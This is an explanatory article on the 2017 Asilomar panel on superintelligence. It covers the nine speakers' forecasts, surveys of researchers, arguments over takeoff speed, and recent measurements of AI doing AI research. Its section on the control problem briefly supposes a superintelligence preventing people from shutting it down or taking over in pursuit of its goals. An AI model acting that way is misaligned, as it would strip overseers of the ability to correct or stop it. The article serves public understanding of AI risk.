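# The 2017 Asilomar panel on superintelligence: what the speakers expected and where they disagreed

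## The panel, its nine speakers and its questions

On the afternoon of Saturday 7 January 2017, nine men discussed superintelligence on stage for about an hour at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the nine, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The other speakers were the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, the AI researchers Demis Hassabis, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the author Sam Harris. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked the questions. Nearly all the speakers expected superintelligence to be built. They disagreed about how quickly it would follow human-level AI, whether people could control it and whether anyone developing it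 could slow down.

The panel was part of Beneficial AI 2017, a conference of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The conference was a sequel to FLI's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). In *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, published in The New York Times, Metz (2018) compared the conference to a 1975 meeting, also in Pacific Grove, where geneticists discussed whether their work might end up harming the world.

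The organisers wanted to learn whether people in AI shared a view of where the field should go. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they condensed existing reports into a list of principles, surveyed the attendees in advance, had small groups debate the wording at the conference and then surveyed everyone again. Twenty-three principles won the support of at least 90% of participants. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), an account by a blogger who attended, describes most of the principles as platitudes but the conference as a very successful effort to make AI safety a respectable subject, with an afternoon on superintelligence held between talks on weapons and lost jobs. It says the event left everyone believing that everyone else valued research on AI's goals, whether or not they really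 did.

### How the afternoon ran

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the full programme. The superintelligence session ran from 15:00 to 18:00 and opened with talks by Shane Legg of the AI laboratory DeepMind, by Bostrom and by Tallinn. Bostrom spoke about how the problems of controlling and governing AI interact, and he referred back to this talk during the discussion. The nine-man panel followed. A second panel, of six researchers, then discussed the technical work that could improve the odds of a good outcome.

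The nine speakers had two questions to discuss. The first was "If we succeed in building human-level AGI, then what are likely outcomes?" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), and the second was what they would like to happen. The morning sessions had already covered how and when human-level AGI might be built, with talks by Hassabis, Kurzweil and Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, and a different panel. Hassabis was the only person on both panels. The other members of the morning panel were LeCun, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Anca Dragan, Guru Banavar, Tom Gruber and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

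The hour began with about three minutes of rapid questions, which each speaker could answer with yes, no or "it's complicated". The panel then discussed timescale, how to slow the process down, risks and their remedies, and upsides (Pepping, 2017, *AI Superintelligence*). The speakers passed a microphone along the row. According to time stamps published by the website Big Think, Kurzweil was talking at the five-minute mark about whether people would recognise human-level AI when they saw it, Harris at 16:25 about the false comfort people take in distant dates, and Musk at 33:15 about what kind of world people should want. During audience questions, somebody from MIT took up Musk's hope that everyone would have access to AI, and asked whether the technology would instead let whoever was ahead pull further ahead.

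The panel lasted an hour, so each of the nine speakers had at most six or seven minutes, and less once the moderator and the audience had spoken. The speakers therefore only outlined most of their positions on stage, though several had argued the same positions at length elsewhere. Chalmers, one of the nine, calls the panel "very male and very crowded" in *conversations, debates, and panels*, a list of recordings on a personal website, and adds, "Despite the cast, it didn't really work."

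### The speakers and their stakes

Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In 2015 he helped create OpenAI, a laboratory that, in Metz's account, aimed to build superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control. That year he also gave FLI $10 million, and he was a sponsor of the Asilomar conference. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* mentions a gift of $7 million to researchers studying the risks of AI, probably part of the same money, passed on by FLI. Musk had already expressed alarm publicly by August 2014, when he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

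Hassabis was co-founder and head of DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory in London. Its program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, in 2016. He and Musk had met at a conference in 2012. According to the magazine article *The control key* (2023), Musk explained in the canteen of his rocket factory that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war or an asteroid strike, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Hassabis was still running the company, by then called Google DeepMind, when he gave the interview reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kurzweil also worked for Google, as a director of engineering. He had spent a long career founding technology companies and writing books about intelligent machines, including *The Singularity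 Is Near*.

Tallinn, a physicist by training, had co-founded the internet telephone service Skype, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and, with Tegmark and others, FLI. Like Musk, he helped pay for the conference. Tegmark was moderating a panel that included a co-founder of his own institute and one of its largest donors.

Three of the academics held FLI grants, and the programme lists all three as presenting at a workshop for grant winners in the days before the conference. Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, led the Future of Humanity Institute there. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with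 Russell and Soares*, also describes him as a member of FLI's board. Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, had earlier worked at Bell Labs and had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main American scientific society. Russell and Selman both served with Tegmark on the committee that organised the conference.

The remaining speakers were Chalmers and Harris. Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, was best known for his work on consciousness, but had long been interested in the singularity, the idea that machines able to improve their own design would soon far surpass people. He described its main idea on Australian television in 1996, before he had heard the term "singularity". Harris was an author and podcaster with degrees in philosophy and neuroscience. He acknowledged on stage that he was an outsider to the field.

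So five of the nine speakers had founded FLI, given it money or taken its grants. Musk and Tallinn paid for work on the subject because they already thought it important, so these ties aren't evidence that anyone adjusted his opinions. They do bear on the choice of speakers, because FLI works to reduce the risks of superintelligence and had mostly picked people who took them seriously. Two well-known doubters, LeCun and Etzioni, were on the morning program instead. LeCun had been among the Facebook employees who tried over dinner in 2014 to talk Musk out of his fears, and Etzioni said in 2018 that worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Agreement among the nine therefore doesn't show what the profession as a whole believed.

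### Four terms and three questions

Human-level AI is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. It could do roughly the same work as anyone in an office, from payroll to the legal department. A pocket calculator is not human-level AI, even though it is better than everyone at arithmetic, because it cannot do other tasks such as answering a letter.

A superintelligence would go well beyond that. It would outdo the best people in the world at nearly everything that takes thought, from planning a surgical operation to preparing a tax return. AlphaGo was not a superintelligence in 2017, because it played Go better than people but did nothing else.

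Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. It is called fast if it takes days or months and slow if it takes years or decades. For example, if a machine matched competent people at every job in January, takeoff would be fast if the machine outperformed every engineering firm, law firm and laboratory by April, and slow if that took 18 years. One way takeoff could happen is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next.

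The control problem is how to ensure that an AI more capable than its makers still does what they want and that they can correct or stop it. People face a mild version when they hire an electrician. They can't judge the wiring themselves, but they can ask a second electrician to check it, withhold payment or send the first one away. With a superintelligence, there may be no other expert good enough to check its work, and it may be able to prevent people from shutting it down. One way to solve the problem is alignment, which means giving an AI goals and behaviour that match what people want, so that they have less need to stop it. The speakers also worried about a race, in which competing developers are each tempted to cut safety work to avoid falling behind.

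These terms help separate three questions that people often confuse: when human-level AI will arrive, how long superintelligence will take after that, and whether anyone will be able to control it. Answering one does little to settle the others. Suppose a forecaster expects human-level AI in 2090 and a takeoff of one week. People would then have decades to prepare but only a few days to correct their mistakes. If a colleague instead expects human-level AI within five years and a takeoff of thirty, people would have almost no time to prepare but a generation to correct mistakes. The control problem could turn out to be solvable or unsolvable under either forecast. A slow takeoff gives people more chances to notice a fault, but they still have to know how to repair it and be willing to stop while they do.

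The organisers had kept the questions separate. They devoted Saturday morning to whether, when and how human-level AI would come. At the workshop, a panel on Wednesday 4 January, which included Selman, had debated "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff", and another on Thursday had discussed what could go wrong with AGI and how to avoid it. In the Saturday afternoon panel, timescale meant the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* reports that some speakers allowed years for this and others only days.

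That distinction is easy to lose in retelling. Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* reports that all the speakers agreed superintelligence might be only years or a decade away, but none of the remarks it then quotes gives an arrival date for anything.

### The recording and the quotations

According to Slate Star Codex, policy at the Asilomar conference discouraged attendees from writing up who had said what, so that nobody would have to worry about how a remark might look in a report. The organisers called this arrangement a "FrieNDA", after the non-disclosure agreement, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released videos and slides only with the speaker's approval. The panel's speakers evidently gave theirs, since Harris posted the recording under the title *Superintelligence* (2017) on 30 January, a little over three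 weeks after the event. The *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) listed it on 2 February among the conference videos already on YouTube.

Readers have mostly seen the speakers' words in excerpts of varying quality. Big Think gives time stamps for its excerpts, including Musk's remarks about people and machines in a separate article, so anyone can check them against the video. Metz and Marketing AI Institute quote a few sentences each. The Trustless Computing Association's set of extracts is the longest, with passages from Kurzweil, Bostrom, Hassabis and Musk, but also the roughest. It attributes the audience question about pulling ahead to "Eric Rinolson of MIT", almost certainly Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist and a member of the organising committee. It quotes Musk as saying that the alternative to superintelligence is that "civilization is destroyed", where both Metz and Big Think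 have "civilization ending". Errors this small don't change the meaning, so the extracts are good evidence of what a speaker meant but weaker evidence of the exact words. None of these sources quotes Chalmers, Russell or Tallinn from the panel, so their views have to come from what they said and wrote on other occasions.

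## Why nearly every speaker said superintelligence will come

Tegmark began by asking whether superintelligence is possible. Each speaker said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No". Metz writes that the audience laughed because everyone knew Musk thought superintelligence was both possible and very dangerous. Tegmark also asked whether it will actually happen. According to Marketing AI Institute, the speakers said yes without hesitation, apart from Musk, who was clearly joking, and Bostrom, who said "probably". Harris said yes but added that a catastrophe or some other world-changing event might prevent it.

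Accounts differ on when Musk made his joke. Metz places it at the question of whether superintelligence is possible. Marketing AI Institute places it at the question of whether superintelligence will happen, and says all nine speakers called it possible. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) places it later still, when Tegmark asks about timing. Musk may have joked more than once. The difference hardly affects the count, since later in the hour he said that people were heading for either superintelligence or the end of civilization, which implies that he thought superintelligence was possible.

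### From "possible" to "will happen"

Answering yes to the first question doesn't commit anyone to answering yes to the second. A bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland would break no law of physics, but nobody expects to drive across one. The best argument for both answers has three premises:

1. Intelligence is a kind of information processing, so things other than brains can have it.
2. No law of physics caps information processing at the human level.
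3. People will go on improving their machines unless something stops them.

The claims about information processing and physics are enough to show that superintelligence is possible. To conclude that it will happen, one also has to believe that progress will continue. Neither Bostrom nor Harris doubted that such a machine could exist, but both allowed that people might never build it, Bostrom by saying "probably" and Harris by mentioning a catastrophe.

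Anyone who thinks the brain is a physical object will find it hard to fault the argument that superintelligence is possible. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes the brain as ordinary particles that can compute because of how they are put together, and argues that physics allows people to build something more intelligent out of the same particles. In Big Think's *Is AI a species-level threat to humanity?*, Tegmark calls the opposite view, that only living things made of cells can be intelligent, "carbon chauvinism". The argument doesn't depend on digital computers. If brains rely on some physical process that digital computers can't reproduce, engineers could in principle use that process too.

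Marketing AI Institute gives a similar list of assumptions behind the panel's answers, but makes a stronger claim about physics, that nothing physical limits the growth of processing power. This is probably false, since signals can't travel faster than light and every computer gives off heat, but the argument only needs the limit to be well above the human brain. Go offers a small piece of evidence that it is, at least in one field. People had studied the game for thousands of years when, according to Slate Star Codex, AlphaGo won with moves that human masters had dismissed as stupid centuries ago, and the champion Ke Jie concluded that no human had come near the truth of the game. This shows that clever people can work at something for a long time without reaching the limit of what is possible, though Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it doesn't show that machines can outdo people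 at running a hospital.

The premise about progress is the weakest of the three, because progress can continue forever and still fall short. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of ability and the best machine scores 50. If the machine gains 20 points in the first decade, 10 in the second, 5 in the third and so on, it improves in every decade but never passes 90. The argument therefore works only if progress doesn't fade away like this, which only the record of actual machines can show. The argument also sets no date, so someone could accept all three premises and expect superintelligence in ten years or in a thousand.

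### Dennett, Brooks and Etzioni

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who wrote mainly about the mind, challenged the step from "possible" to "will happen". In March 2019 he debated Chalmers before more than 1,200 people in Brooklyn, and Brockman (2019) published the event as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* Dennett granted that conscious AI is possible in principle but doubted that anyone would see it, and he complained that philosophers fuss over logical possibilities that are negligible in every other respect. There is a good argument for his position. Physics allows many things that nobody will ever build, because they would cost a great deal and nobody needs them.

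Dennett's doubt is more convincing when applied to conscious machines than to superintelligent ones. A company gains a lot if its accounting software does better accounts, but nothing obvious if the software has feelings. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance alone, so a machine could meet his definition without having any experiences. Anyone who applies Dennett's doubt to superintelligence has to explain why companies would stop paying for better performance at around the human level.

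Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had a different complaint. At a conference Amazon held in Palm Springs in March 2018, Harris warned that competition might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. According to Metz, Brooks answered, "This is something you have made up," and implied that nobody could ever prove Harris's argument right or wrong. The same complaint applies to the panel's second answer. If a speaker predicts superintelligence but gives no date, nobody can ever show that he was wrong.

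Brooks was right that a prediction with no date is worth little as a forecast, though it may still be true. The claim that superintelligence will never come has much the same problem, since no amount of waiting would prove it. Dates and intermediate milestones make the disagreement testable. Forecasts about Go, for instance, were specific enough to be proved wrong. Before 2016, even leading researchers assumed that a machine able to beat the best Go players was about ten years off. Two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, LeCun said that such a machine was unlikely to exist.

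Etzioni, who was in the audience at Palm Springs, went on stage and argued against Harris for three minutes. He said that AI systems were so limited that it made no sense to spend so much time worrying about superintelligence, and that the people who worried were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not people working on AI. The strongest version of this argument is that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology they don't yet understand, just as engineers in 1850 could not have written good safety rules for jet airliners because they didn't know what a jet engine was.

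The Future of Life Institute replies that a small chance of disaster justifies a modest amount of safety research, just as people buy home insurance without expecting a fire, and that some of the problems may take decades to solve. Etzioni's premise that AI systems are limited is also weaker now. By January 2026 Hassabis was describing rapid progress in coding and mathematics, with more difficulty in the natural sciences, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). Some of the people who worried did work on AI, including Hassabis, Russell and Selman, though their views aren't evidence of what thousands of other researchers thought.

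### How much nine matching answers are worth

What we can infer about AI researchers from the speakers' agreement depends heavily on how the organisers chose the speakers. If half of all AI researchers believe superintelligence will come, nine picked at random would all say yes only about 0.2% of the time. If nine in ten believe it, nine picked at random would all say yes about 39% of the time. Nine matching answers from a random group would therefore be strong evidence that the belief is widespread. But organisers who mostly invite people who already take superintelligence seriously will hear nine matching answers in either case, so the answers are almost no evidence of what the profession believes.

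The speakers also answered aloud, one after another, in front of colleagues and two men who had helped pay for the conference. Anyone with a doubt had to voice it after hearing several people say yes. Bostrom and Harris still qualified their answers, so the pressure to agree can't have been overwhelming, but a secret ballot might have produced more qualified answers.

The principles that participants endorsed are better evidence of what the wider conference thought. One of them, which 33rd Square reprints, is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, and it begins with the words "There being no consensus". At least nine in ten participants supported each principle on the final list. So a large majority at Asilomar agreed that the field had no consensus on how far AI could go, although nine speakers at the same conference agreed that it could go far beyond people.

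None of this weakens the argument from physics, which doesn't depend on how many people accept it. It matters more for the forecast, because whether people will keep improving their machines depends on money, politics and luck as well as computer science, and nobody on the stage had special knowledge of all of these.

### What surveys of researchers found

A survey avoids the problem of hand-picked speakers if researchers choose whom to ask by a fixed rule. In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) approached every researcher who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, defines in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human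 workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching that point within 45 years, or by 2061.

That is a high bar, because a machine that is better than people at everything is already more than human-level AI, though not necessarily a superintelligence. An earlier poll, which Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013, set a lower bar. It asked four groups of experts when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer gave a 50% chance by 2040, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. FLI's poll of AI researchers at its 2015 Puerto Rico conference had a similar median, 2045, although some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more.

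AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023. The table uses figures that AI Impacts has collected.

| Survey | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

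The last column is the most relevant to the panel's second question. Researchers who put the chance at 90% by 2186 think such machines will probably come, and Bostrom said the same on stage. The panel's answer was therefore much closer to ordinary opinion among machine-learning researchers than its guest list would suggest. Etzioni could still be right that few of these researchers worried about superintelligence in 2018, since they could expect it without fearing it.

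One weakness of the surveys is that roughly four in five researchers, or more, didn't answer. Those who find the subject silly may have been more likely to ignore the invitation, which would make belief look more common than it is. A worse problem is that small changes in wording moved the predicted dates a long way. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first version of the paper by Grace and colleagues, the same group of researchers gives a 50% chance of machines beating people at all tasks within 45 years, but expects the automation of all jobs to take about 120. That makes little sense, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can do every job. According to AI Impacts' *Some survey results*, the questions about jobs had the researchers consider several particular occupations before considering all of them. Thinking about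 real jobs, such as a surgeon's, perhaps reminded people of difficulties they overlooked when asked about "tasks".

The dates also shifted in response to recent events. The 50% date hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came 13 years closer in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, which is probably a large part of the reason, although the 2023 survey also drew on a wider set of conferences and journals. An estimate that can move so far after one year of surprises can't have rested on much knowledge of what remained to be done.

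Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, called Musk's warnings "alarmist" in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. In his 2017 survey, which AI Impacts also lists, Walsh asked specialists and the public when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. The 200 AI experts said 2061, the 101 robotics experts said 2065, and the 548 non-experts said 2039. By 2023, the researchers in the AI Impacts survey had moved more than halfway towards the public's date, which had looked too early in 2017.

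Past predictions about technology give little reason to trust either the optimists or the doubters. The Future of Life Institute recalls that in 1956 the founders of AI hoped ten men working for one summer could make a significant advance on problems such as language and self-improvement. It also notes that in 1933 physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

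### The dates that speakers gave

Few of the panelists liked to name a year. Kurzweil, the exception, had long predicted human-level AI by 2029. Others in the field were just as reluctant. For a book of interviews published by Packt, the interviewer asked 23 people for the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. Five refused, and most of the other 18 would answer only anonymously.

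At a New York University symposium in January 2016, Selman described his colleagues' views rather than his own. He said that a good number of AI researchers could imagine systems covering about 90% of human intelligence within a few decades, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The future of AI quotes and highlights from today's NYU symposium* (2016). At the same event, Hassabis hoped for major progress within decades. Two other prominent researchers there were more doubtful. Tom Dietterich talked at length about the remaining obstacles, and Eric Horvitz thought human-level AI might be quite far off because people understood so little about the mind.

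Hassabis has changed his estimate the most visibly. In 2018 he told Metz that things would get serious "in the decades to come". In a January 2026 conversation reported by Digital Watch, ten years after the New York symposium, he put the chance of AI with human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade at 50%. The other guest, Dario Amodei, was less cautious. Amodei, who had sat on the technical panel that followed the nine speakers at Asilomar and now runs the AI company Anthropic, stood by a prediction that AI would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields by 2026 or 2027, because AI that writes code and does research helps to build its successors.

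The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected a longer wait, giving a 10% chance by 2027, the later of Amodei's two years, and a 50% chance by 2047. Their answers were at least two years old when Hassabis and Amodei spoke, and their views may have changed again since. The heads of AI companies are worth listening to because they see unreleased systems first, but they also raise money by promising a great deal soon. Part of the gap may again come from the wording. Hassabis was talking about cognitive abilities, while the survey asked about every task, including physical work such as laying bricks.

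## How fast human-level AI would become superintelligence

Tegmark asked the panel how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI, and the speakers disagreed. Marketing AI Institute quotes Musk as saying that once AI was as smart as the smartest and most inventive person, it could need "only a matter of days" to overtake "the sum of humanity". Several others said it would take years. 33rd Square describes that as the consensus, and Nature World News (2017) reports that nobody said more than 100 years.

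Hassabis gave no figure. He said the speed would depend on the basic design of the first system to reach human level, and that the timescale would make a big difference because society might not be able to respond in time. Bostrom said a slow transition would be great, but he found it hard to see how it could be slow when the first developer to get there would gain so much, according to Trustless Computing Association. He had also leaned toward a fast transition in 2015, when he told a meeting that an intelligence explosion was very likely after human-level AI, according to HuffPost's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015*.

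Selman doubted that AI would reach human level at a single moment from which the time to superintelligence could be counted. He expected an uneven process in which AI would pass people in a number of areas, "but not in all at the same time". Kurzweil expected people to dispute whether AGI had arrived. He said they dismiss every advance as not really AI, and gave chess, Go and self-driving cars as examples. By the time the controversy settled, he said, "we will realize that it's been around for a few years", as quoted by Big Think. Kurzweil has also written that computers will match "and then quickly exceed" people by 2029 in the areas where people still lead, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*. But he has long put the singularity at 2045, sixteen years later. The two dates are consistent if machines overtake people quickly and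 then need longer to get far ahead.

These accounts don't include individual answers from Chalmers, Harris, Russell or Tallinn. The disagreement was milder than it sounds, because Musk said "could", and someone who expects a ten-year takeoff can still agree that a ten-day one is possible.

### The argument for days

The case for a fast takeoff goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper quoted in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

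Good's argument leaves out how much better each machine would be than the last. If the improvements shrink quickly enough, the machines' intelligence levels off. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers tried to fill this gap. He divided the process into three stages: human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any person, and AI as far beyond the best person as that person is beyond a mouse. To get from the second stage to the third, he assumed that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. He listed diminishing returns among the things that could make this assumption false. He also used loose phrases such as "soon after" for the timing, so his argument is compatible with either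 days or years.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has a simple relation for the speed:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

The AI improves faster with more optimisation power, which is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and more slowly with more recalcitrance, which is how hard it is to improve. Bostrom argued that optimisation power would rise steeply once the AI did most of the work on itself, because each improvement would also make it better at that work.

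He also gave reasons to think the transition could be fast. A developer with enough computers to train one human-level AI could probably run many copies of it at once. The AI could read more in days than a person could in a lifetime. And the difference in intelligence between a dull person and a brilliant one, which looks enormous to people, may be a small part of the whole range of possible intelligence. If so, an AI that reaches the dull person's level may soon pass the brilliant one's.

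The best real example of "days" came nine months after the panel. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to nil. So a machine can go from beginner to far beyond the best human in three days. AlphaGo Zero had an advantage that few other learners have, though, because a computer can play out a game of Go in moments and always determine who won. People also wrote its learning method, which stayed the same throughout, so the system didn't redesign itself.

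### What "days" would require

Bostrom's relation shows which assumptions lead to an explosion. Let *I* be the AI's ability, with human-level AI at 1 and superintelligence at about 1,000, which is ten doublings away. The threshold is arbitrary, but it makes the cases easy to compare. Suppose the first doubling takes a year in every case.

| Effort | Resistance | Rate of improvement | Time for each doubling | Ten doublings |
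|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, supplied by people | Constant | Constant (steady) | 1 year, 2 years, 4 years … | 1,023 years |
| Grows with *I* | Grows with *I* | Constant (steady) | 1 year, 2 years, 4 years … | 1,023 years |
| Grows with *I* | Constant | Proportional to *I* (exponential) | 1 year each | 10 years |
| Grows with *I* | Falls as 1/*I* | Proportional to *I*² (explosive) | 1 year, 6 months, 3 months … | Just under 2 years |

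AI that improves AI doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. If each improvement is harder than the last by the same factor as the AI has improved, the added difficulty cancels the added ability, and growth is as steady as if people had done the work.

Even explosive growth takes almost two years here because the early doublings are slow. To fit all ten doublings into a week, an exponential takeoff would need one every 17 hours, and an explosive takeoff would need to complete its first in three and a half days. In Musk's version, if "the sum of humanity" means several billion times the ability of one person, the AI needs about 33 doublings, or one every five hours for a week. Running more copies of the AI could provide part of that increase, but only as many copies as the world's computers can hold.

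Anyone who predicts that the transition would take days must therefore believe that human-level AI could double its ability in a few days at most, almost from the start. That is hard to believe if each doubling needs a new training run, since training a leading model usually takes weeks or months. It is easier to believe if the AI can find large improvements without retraining, such as a much better way of using its existing chips.

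The table's weakness is that intelligence has no natural unit. The same improvement may double a system's score on one test and raise it by 5% on another, so growth that looks explosive on one scale can look steady on the other. Measuring how much time or computing power a system needs to reach a fixed result avoids most of this problem.

### The argument for years or decades

Faster thinking speeds up only part of research. Suppose a project takes ten months, six spent thinking and writing code and four waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the thinking and coding a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over four months, so it goes about two and a half times as fast. Making the AI a thousand times faster would barely shorten the project further. Shortening it much more would require either more chips, which factories take years to supply, or getting the same knowledge from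 fewer experiments.

Ideas also become harder to find. According to *Does AI speed up research?*, a newsletter article, research productivity has fallen dramatically while the number of researchers has grown dramatically. In the best-known estimate, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up the usual pace of progress in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In Bostrom's terms, resistance rose more than 18-fold, but chips kept improving at the old pace because the industry kept adding researchers. This history supports both sides, since it shows that resistance can rise a great deal and that enough extra effort can cancel the rise. Believers in a fast takeoff expect copies of an AI to supply that effort.

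Selman approached the problem through computational complexity, the study of how many steps a problem needs as it gets larger. *AI Researcher Bart Selman* (Kumar, 2016) describes his small FLI grant to estimate how quickly AI could become superhuman in different categories of thinking. For some problems, even a much faster computer helps little. If a puzzle consists of on–off switches and the only method is to try every combination, each extra switch doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more switches. For other problems, the work grows more slowly. Selman said that the best reasoning programs once combined 200 or 300 facts, and 25 years later could combine millions. An AI that improved itself would therefore advance quickly in some kinds of thinking and slowly in others.

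Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, made a more sarcastic case in his talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, ten weeks before the panel. He compared the intelligence explosion with the question of whether the first atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists could answer that question because they knew the laws of nuclear reactions, but nobody knows equivalent laws for minds. He also pointed out that recent progress in AI came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. A trained network had no obvious part that made it good at improving itself, so the only way to make it better was to retrain it on more data.

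Cegłowski was right that leading AI systems come from long and expensive training. But his argument doesn't cover an AI that designs the next system instead of modifying its own network. Like a human researcher, such an AI can propose a training method, test it on a small model and read the results. How well AI does this work has become the most useful evidence on takeoff.

### How good AI has become at AI research

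Experiments are the most likely bottleneck, so a researcher who needs fewer of them is very valuable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. The AI being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every attempt, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each problem, and only the best human attempt at each problem counted.

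To reach the same result, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the strongest model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The model would typically have needed about 17 hours where an expert used the full 40. The estimate is rough, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. In the ten-month project, a saving of this size would cut the four months of experiments to less than two, and the whole project would run between five and six times as fast.

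Between 2023 and December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on these problems doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3 months. At that pace ten doublings take two and a half years, which is a slow takeoff, though much faster than anything in the history of computer chips. The points since December 2025 lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so growth in that period has been exponential. Explosive growth would keep curving upwards on that scale. The growth rate has risen only once, and less than a year of data since then is too little to tell whether it will keep rising.

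The models have learned to reach good answers much sooner, but the quality of their final answers has kept improving at the same rate. Measured against the experts' results, and regardless of how long the models took, that quality doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a component that wasn't already in the research literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts. The human experts' submissions contained no such inventions either. Most people and most models combined known methods. The result may reflect the limits of working for 40 hours on one chip more than the limits of AI.

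Real laboratories are messier than these tests, which gave quick, clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the older Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Those experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. One leading model rarely repeated an experiment.

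### Whether the process feeds itself

AI progress becomes an explosion if each gain speeds up research enough to bring the next gain just as soon, even with no new chips. As Jaffe and Sherburn describe, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) calculated the threshold for this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Research effort must become about 17% more effective for every point that AI gains on an index of general capability. From the speed-ups that AI companies had reported, they estimated a gain of about 9%, so the process wasn't yet self-sustaining.

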